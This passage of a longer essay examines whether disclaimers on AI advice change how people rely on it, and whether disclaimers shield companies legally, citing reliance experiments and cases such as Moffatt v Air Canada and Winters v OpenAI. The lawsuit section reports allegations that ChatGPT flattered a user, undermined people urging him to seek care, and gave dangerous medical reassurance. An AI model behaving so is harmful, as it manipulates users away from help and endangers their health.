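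The regulators cite a study by Wang and Keys that found both kinds of effect. Some customers who had been paying their full balance every month paid less after seeing the three-year figure. Customers who also saw a warning that their current payments would never clear the debt paid $24 a month more. Lenders used set rules to decide which customers saw which message, rather than assigning them at random, so differences between the customers may explain some of the contrast.

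In a British experiment, the FCA added risk warnings to short social-media advertisements for financial products. Fewer people then looked for more information. People also understood the risks less well and more often chose an unsuitable product. This may be because a compulsory warning makes an advertisement look complete or official, though the result alone isn't enough to establish that.

Changing how a choice is presented may work better than adding a warning. In an online experiment with imaginary credit card bills, FCA researchers removed the minimum payment from the screen where people entered an amount, and repayments rose by nearly 20 percent. After its own warning failed, the Dutch regulator also favored changing how lenders present choices over relying on information to make borrowers more careful (AFM, 2018).

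Evidence from other markets is mixed too. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which risk warnings changed how people judged prescription drugs, but also several studies in which warnings did little. The AFM cites research on cigarette packs to argue that frightening people is hardly effective. That reading is disputed, and a graphic picture on a pack has many chances to work because a smoker decides whether to light up many times a day, whereas Maria may invest her retirement savings only once.

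### A standing notice and a specific one

An AI assistant could show "This is not financial advice" under every answer about money. Or it could show a specific notice only when someone is about to invest, such as "If you owe money on a credit card, paying it off will probably gain you more than this fund." The second notice is an invented example, but it has several features of the warnings that worked.

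The warning gives Maria a fact she may not have considered and names something she can do instead. It also makes clear whom it applies to: she can ignore it if she has no card debt, and if she owes $30,000, she has an alternative that requires no adviser and no search among thousands of funds. It appears while she can still change her mind, and rarely enough that she might not get used to it. Plain wording also helps. *Jargon in Consumer Information*, a paper on mutual funds by two SEC economists and a co-author (Chin, Scholl and VanEpps, 2026), notes that complicated language makes decisions harder in many settings.

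The standing notice has none of these advantages. Maria may not know what legal distinction it refers to, and even if she does, it gives her no reason to prefer a savings account to Fund X. Like some of the Australians who discussed the general advice warning, she may assume the company is only protecting itself.

The specific notice would still leave out the care home and anything else its author hadn't thought of. It is also generic advice, so a company that uses notices mainly to avoid appearing to advise people has a reason to prefer the vague one, even if the specific one would help Maria more.

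## What disclaimers do to reliance on AI advice

A notice that stops Maria from putting $40,000 into Fund X helps her if she has credit-card debt, but it may cost her money if she has a good pension. So counting how many people ignore advice after a warning doesn't show whether the warning helped. Reliance is how closely a person's decision follows the advice they received. Over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than one's own judgment and rejecting it when it is worse. Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only if they know which advice was good, so most experiments use logic puzzles or medical facts instead of questions like Maria's.

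### How to measure reliance

When the advice is a number, weight of advice measures how far a person moves toward it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose Maria plans to put $20,000 in shares, the assistant suggests $40,000, and she settles on $35,000. Her $15,000 increase is three quarters of the $20,000 gap between her plan and the suggestion, so the weight is 0.75. It would be 0 if she had kept to $20,000 and 1 if she had taken the advice in full. The weight doesn't depend on whether the advice was good.

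Questions with right and wrong answers allow two more useful measures. Suppose 100 tenants wrongly believe that they can ignore an eviction notice. An assistant correctly tells them to answer it, and 70 change their minds. The rate of switching to correct advice is 70 percent, and the 30 who didn't switch have under-relied. Another 100 tenants correctly believe that they must answer, but the assistant tells them they can ignore the notice, and 60 keep their answer. The rate of keeping a correct answer is 60 percent, and the 40 who switched have over-relied.

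A warning that makes people suspicious of all advice makes them more likely to reject bad advice but less likely to follow good advice. To improve both, it has to help people tell good advice from bad.

Researchers can calculate these rates only if people answer once before they see the advice. Without a first answer, researchers can only count how often the final answer matches the AI's, and some people would have given that answer without the advice.

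### Why stated trust is a poor substitute

Asking people how much they trust an answer is easier than observing what they do with it, but their stated trust can differ from their behavior. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in the United States. In the first, most participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw ChatGPT's own notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word passage on why AI-generated text can be biased or false. Everyone then rated their agreement with seven statements about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

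The long passage lowered people's trust in AI, but the article still swayed them about as much as it swayed people who had read no warning. ChatGPT's notice had no significant effect on trust or reliance. The researchers calculated that the results on reliance were almost six times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one.

In the second experiment, the article contained invented experts and statistics. A longer warning about AI again lowered trust without significantly reducing reliance. A 77-word correction shown after the article did reduce reliance. It told readers that the article's evidence was largely incorrect and listed criticisms of the theory. The effects of the warning and the correction didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't prove that corrections work better. Readers who got both ended up with views statistically indistinguishable from those of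 people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

Participants read a political article rather than asking for personal advice, and they may already have had opinions about taxes. Still, this is the most direct test described here of the notice ChatGPT users see, and it supports the claim that such a notice barely matters.

Behavior can also change while trust stays the same. In an experiment on medical questions in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), people agreed with an AI less often when some of its answers began with an admission of uncertainty. They rated its trustworthiness at 3.86 out of 5, about the same as the 3.90 given by people who saw no such admissions.

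*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) relies entirely on stated opinions and is weak evidence. Fifty-two people rated short, general paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer at the top, at the end, in bold at the end, or not at all. The disclaimer's placement made no significant difference. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and paragraphs without one scored 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 for the others. These ratings are a poor guide to what disclaimers do, since people reported nearly as much influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there.

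### Logic questions and bean jars

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) measured reliance more carefully. They recruited 400 people online and gave each two logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered each question, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice, and chose at random which a participant saw. Correct answers earned a small bonus.

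One group saw the advice alone. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with the words the model had been least likely to produce highlighted in red. A fourth saw the reasoning but had to work out the final answer from it, a form of added friction.

The table shows the results for the logic questions. It excludes cases where a participant's first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether the participant relied on it.

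| Logic questions | Advice alone | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Answer withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice that was better than their own answer | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Followed advice that was no better | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Ratio of the first rate to the second | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

All three changes reduced over-reliance. Withholding the answer and highlighting also seem to have made people less likely to follow good advice, though those drops were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio Bo and colleagues use to measure appropriate reliance. With the disclaimer, five more people in every 100 followed the advice when it was better, and 12 fewer did when it was no better.

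This is evidence, though not overwhelming evidence, against the claim that warnings barely change what people do. The improvement in the ratio had a p-value of 0.04 and was one of twelve such comparisons in the experiment. If those comparisons were independent and nothing had worked, there would be about a 39 percent chance of at least one result this good. They overlap, so the true chance is lower. The result also comes from only two questions, and the disclaimer didn't significantly improve people's final scores. Across all groups, participants got 36 percent of the logic questions right alone and 46 percent after the advice. They would have reached 62 percent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

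The ratio can also make a warning look better than it is. Someone who follows 10 percent of good advice and 2 percent of bad advice has a high ratio of 5 but misses 90 percent of the good advice.

In the jar task, the disclaimer significantly lowered the average weight of advice, meaning people moved less toward the AI's number, but it did not help them use the advice better. When reliance is defined as moving more than halfway toward the advice, the share who followed better advice fell from 80 to 74 percent, and the share who followed worse advice fell from 61 to 53 percent. Neither change was significant. Withholding the final number was worse, because people then followed good and bad advice equally often, at 45 percent, and spent much longer on the task.

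The disclaimer may have worked better on logic questions because it told people to verify the advice. People can check an answer to a logic question using the question alone, but someone looking at a photograph of a jar can only guess again, and the researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources. Maria's question is more like the jar question, because she can't confirm that $40,000 is right by rereading the answer. Unlike the participants, though, she could call an adviser.

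The experiment may also understate how much people rely on AI in daily life. Participants had to answer before seeing the advice, which encourages independent thought, while many people ask an assistant before they have formed a view.

People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had chosen well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Among people who followed the AI's advice, only those who had seen the disclaimer became significantly less confident when the advice was bad than when it was good.

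### "I'm not sure, but"

A disclaimer applies to every answer, but an assistant can also express doubt about a particular one. Kim and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but".

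| | No AI | AI, no doubt expressed | AI, "I'm not sure" | AI, "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points. The impersonal wording had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People in both groups were still no more accurate than those who had no AI. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, only 33 percent of people answered correctly, compared with 65 percent of those who had no AI.

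Kim and colleagues assigned the doubtful phrases at random, so an answer that began "I'm not sure" was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The phrase seems to have worked by making people check the answer. Among those who saw the first-person version, 34 percent reported doing their own internet search when an answer expressed doubt, compared with 23 percent when it didn't.

Checking helps when half the AI's answers are wrong, but current models are right far more often than that on many medical questions. A separate analysis by Kim and colleagues can be used to estimate the effect of expressing doubt when the AI is more accurate. In the first-person group, an expression of doubt lowered people's accuracy from 92.2 to 89.2 percent when the AI was right, and raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 percent when the AI was wrong. Doubt on every answer would therefore improve people's overall accuracy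 only if the AI were right less than about 74 percent of the time. If the AI were right 90 percent of the time, it would lower their accuracy by about two percentage points. These estimates are rough, and they treat all mistakes as equally serious, which is wrong for medicine.

A newer experiment found no benefit even though half of the AI's answers were wrong. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

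Word-level shading made people agree with the AI more often, in 73 percent of cases instead of 67. The scores for each step made people check less. They clicked on links in 32 percent of cases and searched the web in 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent among people who saw no scores. Accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in every group, with no significant differences.

The two studies differ in several ways, so it isn't clear why one kind of uncertainty helped and the others didn't. "I'm not sure" is hard to miss and easy to understand, while a diagram of scores can look like evidence that someone has already checked the answer. One participant who saw the step-by-step scores said the AI seemed "to summarize all key information". The model also produced the scores, and models are often overconfident about wrong answers, so a wrong answer may show little red, which gives people a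 reason to believe it.

### What people say they would do about medical advice

Some of the most encouraging evidence about disclaimers comes from a small study of voice assistants. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people read four medication questions aloud to simulated assistants, whose answers could all have caused harm. In one case, a person on a blood thinner asked what to take for a headache, and the assistant listed aspirin and similar painkillers.

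The assistant ended half its answers with a disclaimer that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor". Participants said they would contact a health professional after 19 of the 64 answers with the disclaimer and 4 of the 64 without it.

That is a large difference, but the disclaimer mentioned a doctor just before the researcher asked participants what they would do, so some may have repeated the suggestion without meaning to act on it. A spoken disclaimer is also harder to skip than small print. Across all 128 answers, people said 54 times that they would do what the assistant had suggested.

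The study also included a more specific signal. Before each answer, the assistant repeated the question, sometimes accurately and sometimes in garbled form. People said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases after an accurate version, compared with 21 of 64 after a garbled one. The garbled version gave them evidence that this particular answer might be wrong, but the accurate version reassured them about advice that was just as dangerous.

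*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found no consistent pattern between disclaimers and whether people would seek a second opinion. Its 115 participants were shown 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, seven of which included a disclaimer. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about half to almost nine-tenths with a disclaimer, and varied at least as much without one. The exchanges also differed in the illness, the quality of the advice and the wording of the disclaimer, and everyone saw them in the same order, so the study can't isolate the disclaimers' effect.

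Its results on tone have the same weakness but are still useful. The researchers classed eight replies as confident and seven as tentative. Participants rated how confident the replies sounded, giving the confident ones an average of 4.9 out of 7 and the tentative ones 5.0. Apparently, tentative wording such as "It's probably just eye strain" doesn't sound uncertain to most people. This fits Kim's finding that the exact words matter, and suggests that an assistant would have to state its doubt plainly.

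Even when a warning makes people cautious, they still need a way to recognize a bad answer. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that laypeople could find inaccurate AI answers persuasive and rate them about as highly as a doctor's. Someone who rechecks such an answer may therefore approve it again.

### Financial and legal advice

Experiments on AI advice about money and law have mostly examined whether people can judge the advice, not how disclaimers affect them. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), people made better investment decisions with a personalized adviser than with one that ignored their preferences, provided the personalized adviser had understood those preferences. But they couldn't tell which adviser was better, and an adviser's personality could lead them to trust it more even when its advice was worse.

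If Maria can't tell a good adviser from a bad one, the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help her tell which of the assistant's answers are wrong, so she can only discount all of them. The estimators in Cain's coin-jar experiment had the same problem when they learned that their advisers had a conflict of interest.

For legal advice, *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) compared answers from GPT-4o with answers from British lawyers. In the first experiment, 100 people rated how willing they would be to act on each answer, and only some of them knew whether a lawyer or the model had written it. The study concludes that laypeople can tell the two apart but still favor the model's advice. That preference isn't necessarily over-reliance, because the model's advice may have been as good as the lawyers'. People might also be less willing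 to act on the advice in a real dispute than they said they were in the survey.

The evidence on disclaimers for AI advice comes mainly from medicine and puzzles. It may not apply to financial decisions, where a person can lose more by acting and even a good decision can turn out badly. The warnings about fund fees did help people choose better, but they included guidance on what to look for, which a statement that the assistant is not a financial adviser lacks.

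### The hundredth warning

Each experiment on disclaimers and expressions of doubt in this section lasted a single session, but Maria might see the same notice every day for a year. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research review, warns that users can become desensitized to disclaimers. Bo and colleagues expect that the benefit they found may fade, and several of Bickmore's participants predicted that they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time.

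These expectations are reasonable given how habituation works elsewhere, but they are not measurements. The effect could also grow for some people, for instance if a warning leads them to check an answer and they find it was wrong.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* took clinicians through 21 cases in a row and recorded their trust and whether they accepted the AI's recommendation in each case. Researchers could use the same design to test whether a disclaimer's effect fades, by showing one to half the participants and comparing its effect on the first and last cases. This would cover only one sitting, but a company that runs an assistant could follow the same users for months.

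### What a warning is worth

Whether a warning helps depends on how often the advice is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and how people respond to the warning. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. A user gains $100 by following a right answer, loses $1,000 by following a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by ignoring an answer.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Net result |
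|---|---|---|---|
| No warning: people follow 80% of all answers | 720, gaining $72,000 | 80, losing $80,000 | −$8,000 |
| General warning: people follow 70% of all answers | 630, gaining $63,000 | 70, losing $70,000 | −$7,000 |
| Specific signal: people follow 78% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones | 702, gaining $70,200 | 40, losing $40,000 | +$30,200 |

The general warning changes behavior in 100 of 1,000 cases but saves only $1,000, because in 90 of those cases people ignore a correct answer. A stronger general warning couldn't do much better, since people would only break even if they ignored every answer. The specific signal changes behavior in only 58 cases, but 40 of those changes each prevent a $1,000 loss.

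The general warning becomes harmful if the assistant improves enough. If 950 of 1,000 answers are right, people who follow 80 percent of all the answers gain $36,000 in total, and a warning that lowers that share to 70 percent costs them $4,500. With these gains and losses, the warning starts to do harm once accuracy passes about 91 percent. A company that keeps the same notice while its models get better could therefore go from slightly helping its users to slightly harming them. If a mistake cost $10,000 instead of $1,000, however, the warning would be worthwhile until the assistant was right about 99 percent of the time.

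The same example can roughly illustrate Bo's results. If the assistant is right 900 times, the rates from the logic questions give a net gain of $3,400 without the disclaimer and $19,900 with it. The rates from the jar task, counting any move of more than halfway as following the advice, give $11,000 without it and $13,600 with it. If the assistant is right 950 times, the disclaimer in the jar task costs people $1,700. The calculation assumes that people behave the same way however accurate the assistant is, and the changes in the jar task may have been due to chance.

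A specific signal works only if it appears mostly on wrong answers. Suppose people follow 80 percent of answers without the signal and 30 percent of answers with it. To produce the result in the table, the signal would have to appear on 80 of the 100 wrong answers and only 36 of the 900 right ones. If it appeared on 200 answers chosen at random, people would follow 70 percent of both right and wrong answers, and the net result would be −$7,000, the same as with the general warning.

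A model's own estimate of its uncertainty may not meet that demanding standard. Villavicencio and colleagues used the kind of estimates available in practice, and their participants became no more accurate. For personalized advice, it may be easier to detect a missing fact than a wrong answer. Although an assistant can't determine whether $40,000 is right for Maria, it can check whether she has mentioned any debts and, until she does, withhold the figure or mark it as provisional. None of these experiments tested a signal based on missing facts.

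## Whether a disclaimer protects the company in court

A disclaimer might protect the company that wrote it even if it does nothing for Maria. Suppose she puts $40,000 into Fund X on the assistant's advice, the fund falls by 40 percent, and she sues the company for the $16,000 she lost. The company will point to its disclaimer, but how much that helps depends on the kind of claim she brings. Courts have ruled on very few cases about AI advice so far, and much of the answer has to come from older cases about advice from people.

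### A bank's reference and a surveyor's report

Until *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), English law rarely let people recover money lost through careless advice. An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, so its bank asked the client's bank, Heller. Heller replied that the client was good for its ordinary business, but gave the opinion "without responsibility". The client collapsed and the agency lost about £17,000.

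In Hedley Byrne v Heller (1964), an advertising agency sued Heller, a bank, over a favorable credit reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that someone with special skill can owe a duty of care to a person who they know will trust their advice, even without a contract. But Heller owed no duty, and the agency lost, because the letter giving the reference also disclaimed responsibility for it. An AI company would like a court to treat "This is not financial advice" the same way.

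*Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990) shows why that may not work against a consumer. Mrs. Smith wanted to buy a modest house and paid her lender a small fee to have it valued. The surveyors reported that the house needed no essential repairs. Both the application form and the report disclaimed responsibility for the valuation, and she bought the house without her own survey. Someone had earlier removed the chimney breasts and left the chimneys above without proper support. About eighteen months after the purchase, bricks from the chimneys fell through the roof.

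By then Parliament had passed the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which let a business rely on such a notice only if the notice was reasonable. The surveyors argued that their notice had prevented any duty from arising, so it had no liability to exclude. The judges rejected this because it would have let any business escape the Act by rewording its notice, and they held that the surveyors' notice was unreasonable. Lord Griffiths listed four questions that a court should always consider, and they fit Maria's case fairly well.

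| Question | Mrs. Smith | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Did the two sides have equal bargaining power? | No | No |
| Could she reasonably have got advice elsewhere? | Only by paying for a second inspection | Only by paying for an adviser |
| How difficult was the task? | Fairly easy, since it was a visual inspection | Hard, since it depended on facts she hadn't given |
| Who could better bear the loss? | The surveyors, who could insure against it | Probably the company, though one error could affect thousands of users |

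The third answer helps the company, and the fourth might. The company could add that Mrs. Smith paid for a professional to look at her particular house, while Maria typed a question into a general tool. Still, a court that took these questions seriously would not dismiss Maria's claim because of the notice alone.

For British consumers, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 now requires such notices to be fair. It also stops a business from excluding liability, by any notice, for death or injury caused by its negligence. So if the dizzy man halved his tablets on an assistant's advice and had a stroke, the company could not rely on a notice that excluded liability. He would still have to prove that the company owed him a duty, that it was careless, and that the advice caused the stroke.

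Many American states have a similar rule for financial loss. A business that carelessly supplies false information to guide other people's transactions must pay for losses they suffer by justifiably relying on it. A disclaimer can make that reliance less justifiable. "Check important info" should count more against a tenant who could have looked up a deadline than against Maria, who had no easy way to check the $40,000.

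### The airline and the radio host

Two rulings on chatbots seem to conflict. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that passengers who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, flew, and asked the airline to refund the difference. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but didn't pay.

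Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove five things: that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He awarded C$650.88 in damages. (On his own figures it should have been C$670.88, but he made two C$10 errors in the sums.)

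Air Canada claimed that its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal a copy of them, so the case does not show whether a disclaimer would have protected the company.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) tested a disclaimer in court. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl found within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

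Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes at length the order rejecting Walters's claim against OpenAI. The judge gave three reasons, each sufficient on its own. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it was at fault under the stricter test for public figures. He also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

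OpenAI's warnings mattered most to the first reason, but that reason also rested on Riehl's existing knowledge that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses" and that the version he was using had no data as recent as the lawsuit. The warnings also counted as evidence that OpenAI had tried to prevent harm.

| | *Moffatt* | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued? | The person who used the chatbot | A person the chatbot described |
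| Had the company warned the user? | It produced no warning in evidence | Yes, repeatedly |
| Did the user believe the answer? | Yes, and bought two tickets | No |
| What was the loss? | C$650.88 | None |

The rulings for Moffatt and against Walters are consistent, because the user in Moffatt's case relied on a false answer and lost money, and the user in Walters's case didn't.

The two decisions are harder to reconcile on whether users must check a chatbot's answers. Rivers saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of a website against another, even though the right page was one click away. The Georgia judge thought a reasonable user like Riehl would verify the answer. The best explanation is that an airline decides its own refund policy, so customers can expect its chatbot to state it correctly, whereas OpenAI had no special knowledge of the gun foundation's affairs.

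Maria's case partly resembles both. The AI company doesn't run Fund X, but she believed the answer and acted on it, as Moffatt did. If the company sold her a finance product that could read her bank accounts, it would be more like the airline, because it would have access to the relevant facts.

Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will always give warnings so much weight, because people will naturally believe assistants as the technology becomes more accurate. A company that advertises its model's performance on medical tests will also find it awkward to argue that no reasonable person would have believed the model's answers about medicine. Neither ruling binds other courts, and Goldman thinks the case against OpenAI was too weak for others to learn much from it.

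In July, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss another defamation claim, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false sexual-assault accusations against him. The judge wrote that the dispute opened "a new frontier for defamation law", Claims Journal (2026) reported. The ruling allows the case to continue but does not decide whether Google is liable.

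Defamation is rarely the right claim for someone who took bad advice, because it protects the person the answer describes. If the assistant told Maria that her financial adviser was a convicted fraudster, the adviser, not Maria, could sue. He never agreed to the company's terms, so they couldn't limit his rights. The disclaimer would matter only as evidence of how Maria would have understood the answer.

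### Contracts and consumer protection

Maria did agree to the terms, and a contract can protect the company much more than a notice under an answer can. If the terms limit the company's liability to what she paid in the past year, the limit at $20 a month is $240, or 1.5 percent of her loss. A contract can also require private arbitration, so that no court hears the claim.

American courts enforce many such terms, but not all. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), a hospital in Los Angeles admitted a patient only after he had signed away his right to sue for negligence. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the release, partly because the hospital offered a service of great public importance and patients had no power to bargain. An injured user could argue that medical advice from an assistant is similar. The company would reply that nobody needs its chatbot the way a sick person needs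 a hospital, but that reply is less convincing when the user has no doctor.

Terms can also make it harder to sue for professional malpractice. Anthony Davis, a legal-ethics lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, said that a malpractice claim requires "some kind of a contract" in which one side agrees to give legal advice. That may be too strict, since the lawyer in *Togstad* had not charged a fee or signed anything. Another lawyer suggested that OpenAI could countersue a user for breaking the rule against tailored advice in its October 2025 policy, which applied to users in general. A countersuit is much less likely under the policy that replaced it on November 20, 2026, because the new rule covers people who build or offer AI tools for others.

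Consumer-protection law is about whether the company misled people, so a disclaimer helps only if it corrects the impression the rest of the product gives. American regulators have long held that small print does not make up for a misleading headline. A company that promoted its assistant as "like having a doctor in your pocket" could not rely on a line of gray text that contradicted it.

States can enforce these laws without waiting for an injured user. The Florida Attorney General has sued OpenAI under a state statute as well as the common law. An individual's remedy may be small. California's unfair-competition law, for example, lets a private plaintiff recover money paid to the company, but not compensation for an injury.

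### The pastor's lawsuit

On July 22, 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The account below comes from his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), and he has not yet proved any of it.

Winters began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024, after doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for years. When he asked about a numb thigh in October, ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it interpreted the result and offered him a treatment plan without telling him to consult one. According to the complaint, ChatGPT referred him to providers less often the longer he used it, and eventually stopped.

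In June 2025 he became dizzy while preaching and had to stop the service. Emergency staff examined him and said he seemed stable. Over the following weeks ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed a nervous system disorder, approved of his staying in a recliner, and advised him on prescription drugs. It also drew on his faith. When he wrote that people at church thought he was crazy not to go to the hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On July 13, hours after it told him that tenderness in his groin was probably nothing dangerous, he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors blamed on his lack of movement.

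One of his claims is that OpenAI failed to warn him. His complaint describes a single small label, "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info", and he argues that OpenAI should have warned specifically about dangerous medical advice and emotional dependence. A vague disclaimer can be evidence against the company in a failure-to-warn claim, because it shows the company knew enough to warn people but didn't tell them what the danger was.

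Winters would also have to show that a better warning would have changed what he did. Some American courts presume that people heed adequate warnings, while others require proof. Experiments give OpenAI some support, since they show that general warnings often have little effect. But it would be inconsistent for the company to argue that warnings don't work while relying on its own.

Both sides have evidence on causation. His wife is a nurse, and people around him urged him to see a doctor, so OpenAI can argue that he chose to ignore better advice. He can answer with the messages in which ChatGPT allegedly told him that these people didn't understand his condition. His doctors thought that a series of smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, sitting still may not have started the problem, but ChatGPT's reassurance mattered even more, because a hospital might have found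 the clots in June.

A jury can divide the fault between the two sides, and California reduces an injured person's damages by their share of it. If a jury valued the losses at $1 million and found Winters 30 percent responsible, he would receive $700,000. A warning that fails to defeat a claim could still lower the award, since the jury may assign a larger share of the fault to a user who ignored it.

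Some of the complaint is weak. It relies partly on California's ban on chatbots implying that they are licensed professionals, which took effect almost six months after Winters's embolism. He also seeks damages that belong to a dead person's successors, although he is alive. The argument about what consumers expect refers to "delusional and conspiratorial convictions", which have little to do with his story. His lawyers seem to have taken these passages from other suits, and can amend them. The core of the case is stronger, because the chat logs will show what ChatGPT wrote.

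CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* covers a suit over a fatal overdose, in which OpenAI said the conversations used an older version that is no longer available. In a third case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

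The rulings so far are mostly procedural. In February 2026, an order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at twelve. They mainly concern delusions and suicide rather than medical advice. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The judge held that the parallel state cases wouldn't resolve all the claims, which doesn't settle whether OpenAI was at fault.

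### Is an assistant a product?

Winters would benefit if the court treated ChatGPT as a product, because under strict product liability he could win by proving that a defective design injured him, even if OpenAI took reasonable care. In a negligence case, he must show that OpenAI was careless.

Courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. But it accepted that a technical tool such as an aeronautical chart could be one, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

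An assistant that tells someone to stay in a recliner resembles the book because its words did the harm, but it also resembles faulty software because the company designed the system that produced them. In the best-known AI ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the judge tried to separate the two. The suit was over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used a companion chatbot. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it.

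The headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests that the judge decided whether the chatbot is a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as open. The second reading is safer because the judge ruled at an early stage and the case settled before a decision on the merits. Her distinction between design and content also explains why Winters's complaint focuses so heavily on design choices, such as memory, flattery and features that prolong conversations, rather than on content such as "rest in your recliner".

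A plaintiff can also bring a negligence claim, which does not depend on the AI assistant being a product. In litigation over social media, a California court dismissed the product-liability claims in 2023 but let a negligence claim proceed against all the companies, as the court recounts in *Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third-Party Misconduct and Online Challenge Allegations* (2024).

### Section 230

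Those social-media companies also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. The dizzy man generally can't sue a forum if a stranger on it tells him to stop his tablets.

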